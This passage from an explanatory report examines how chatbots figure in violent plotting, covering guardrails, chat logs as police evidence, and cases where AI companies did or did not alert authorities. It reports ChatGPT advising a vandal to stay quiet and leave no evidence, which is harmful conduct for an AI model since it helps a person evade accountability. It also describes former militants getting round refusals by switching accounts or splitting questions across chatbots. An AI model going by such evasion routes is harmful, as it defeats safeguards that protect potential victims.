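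These differences limit what each kind of evidence can show. A null result among American undergraduates does not mean that a trained unit with its own engineers gains nothing from chatbots. Juelich's interviews, in turn, provide little evidence about whether chatbots make a solitary teenager more dangerous, since the teenager has no unit or trainers and perhaps only one opportunity.

Guardrails probably work differently on individuals and groups as well. Former members told Juelich that refusals were "manageable rather than prohibitive", and that they could change accounts or consult their trainers when a chatbot would not answer. The AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since 2024, when most of the use she describes took place. Writing about biological threats, RAND researcher Steph Guerra, quoted in ADF Magazine, says that cutting off information and materials may stop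 an individual with few resources. She says a well-funded group is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

### Chat logs as evidence

Using a chatbot can also increase the risk of getting caught. Police have long examined search histories, but people tell a chatbot what they want and why, which few would type into a search box. An expert told a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2025 that chat logs increasingly appear in court filings and forensic reports.

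In a minor case from Missouri, a student who had damaged 17 vehicles asked ChatGPT for help avoiding detection, and it advised him to stay quiet and leave no evidence. The conversation ended up in police records, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026), and he pleaded guilty.

Chat logs do not always establish what happened. Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him* describes a husband's legal complaint that quotes his wife's alleged conversations at length. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the charges in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, and nobody has independently verified her side.

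Detection affects the last factor in the chain from intent to completed acts, the share of people not stopped. Suppose that 100 people a year are able to carry out some act and police stop 40 of them, leaving 60. If chatbots raise the number of capable people to 120, but chat logs help police stop half of them, the number of completed acts is still 60. It is unknown whether detection comes close to cancelling uplift in practice, and this depends heavily on whether a company looks at the conversation before the attack or only afterwards.

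### When companies tell the police

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI closed an account on which the future attacker had discussed scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities. According to RMF24's *ChatGPT pomagał nastolatce w planowaniu masakry. Wstrząsające kulisy tragedii w Kanadzie*, staff concluded that the threat did not point to armed violence in the near future, and the company told nobody. The attacker soon moved to a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after police identified her.

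British Columbia has sued OpenAI over its role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In November 2026, departing attorney general Niki Sharma called on the incoming government to continue the case (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026).

In a Florida case in March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the information to local investigators, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. This account comes from *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. According to the article, OpenAI's policy allows a report when reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

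The word "imminent" may explain much of the difference between the two cases. The man in Florida named a deadline, while the attacker in Tumbler Ridge was months away from acting. A rule that requires imminence works better for threats made in anger than for operational planning, which is mostly slow preparation. Closing an account without telling anyone also has a drawback, because the company can no longer monitor a person it had reason to worry about.

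A lower threshold would bring more false alarms. In October 2026 police in Sydney arrested a man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre. Interpol had flagged the conversations, according to The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*. Prosecutors warned of a catastrophe if the court released him. His lawyer said that "there was no weight behind" the words and that they were an outburst after the man had tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. The court remanded him for a mental health assessment.

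Counting prevented attacks therefore requires the same caution as counting assisted ones. The Florida man's lawyer said his client had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought, and some people who threaten murder never attempt it. Even when a company's warning leads to an arrest, we can't be sure that someone would otherwise have died.

Reporting by individual companies works worst against groups like Boko Haram's factions, whose units spread their questions over several chatbots and accounts, so that each company sees only fragments. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that relevant information is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. Such a centre might also help show whether chatbots gave a group uplift, since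 people there could compare the group's conversations with classified reporting on what it could do before and after it used chatbots. The centre would have no access to conversations with an open-weight model on a private computer, because no company has a record of them.
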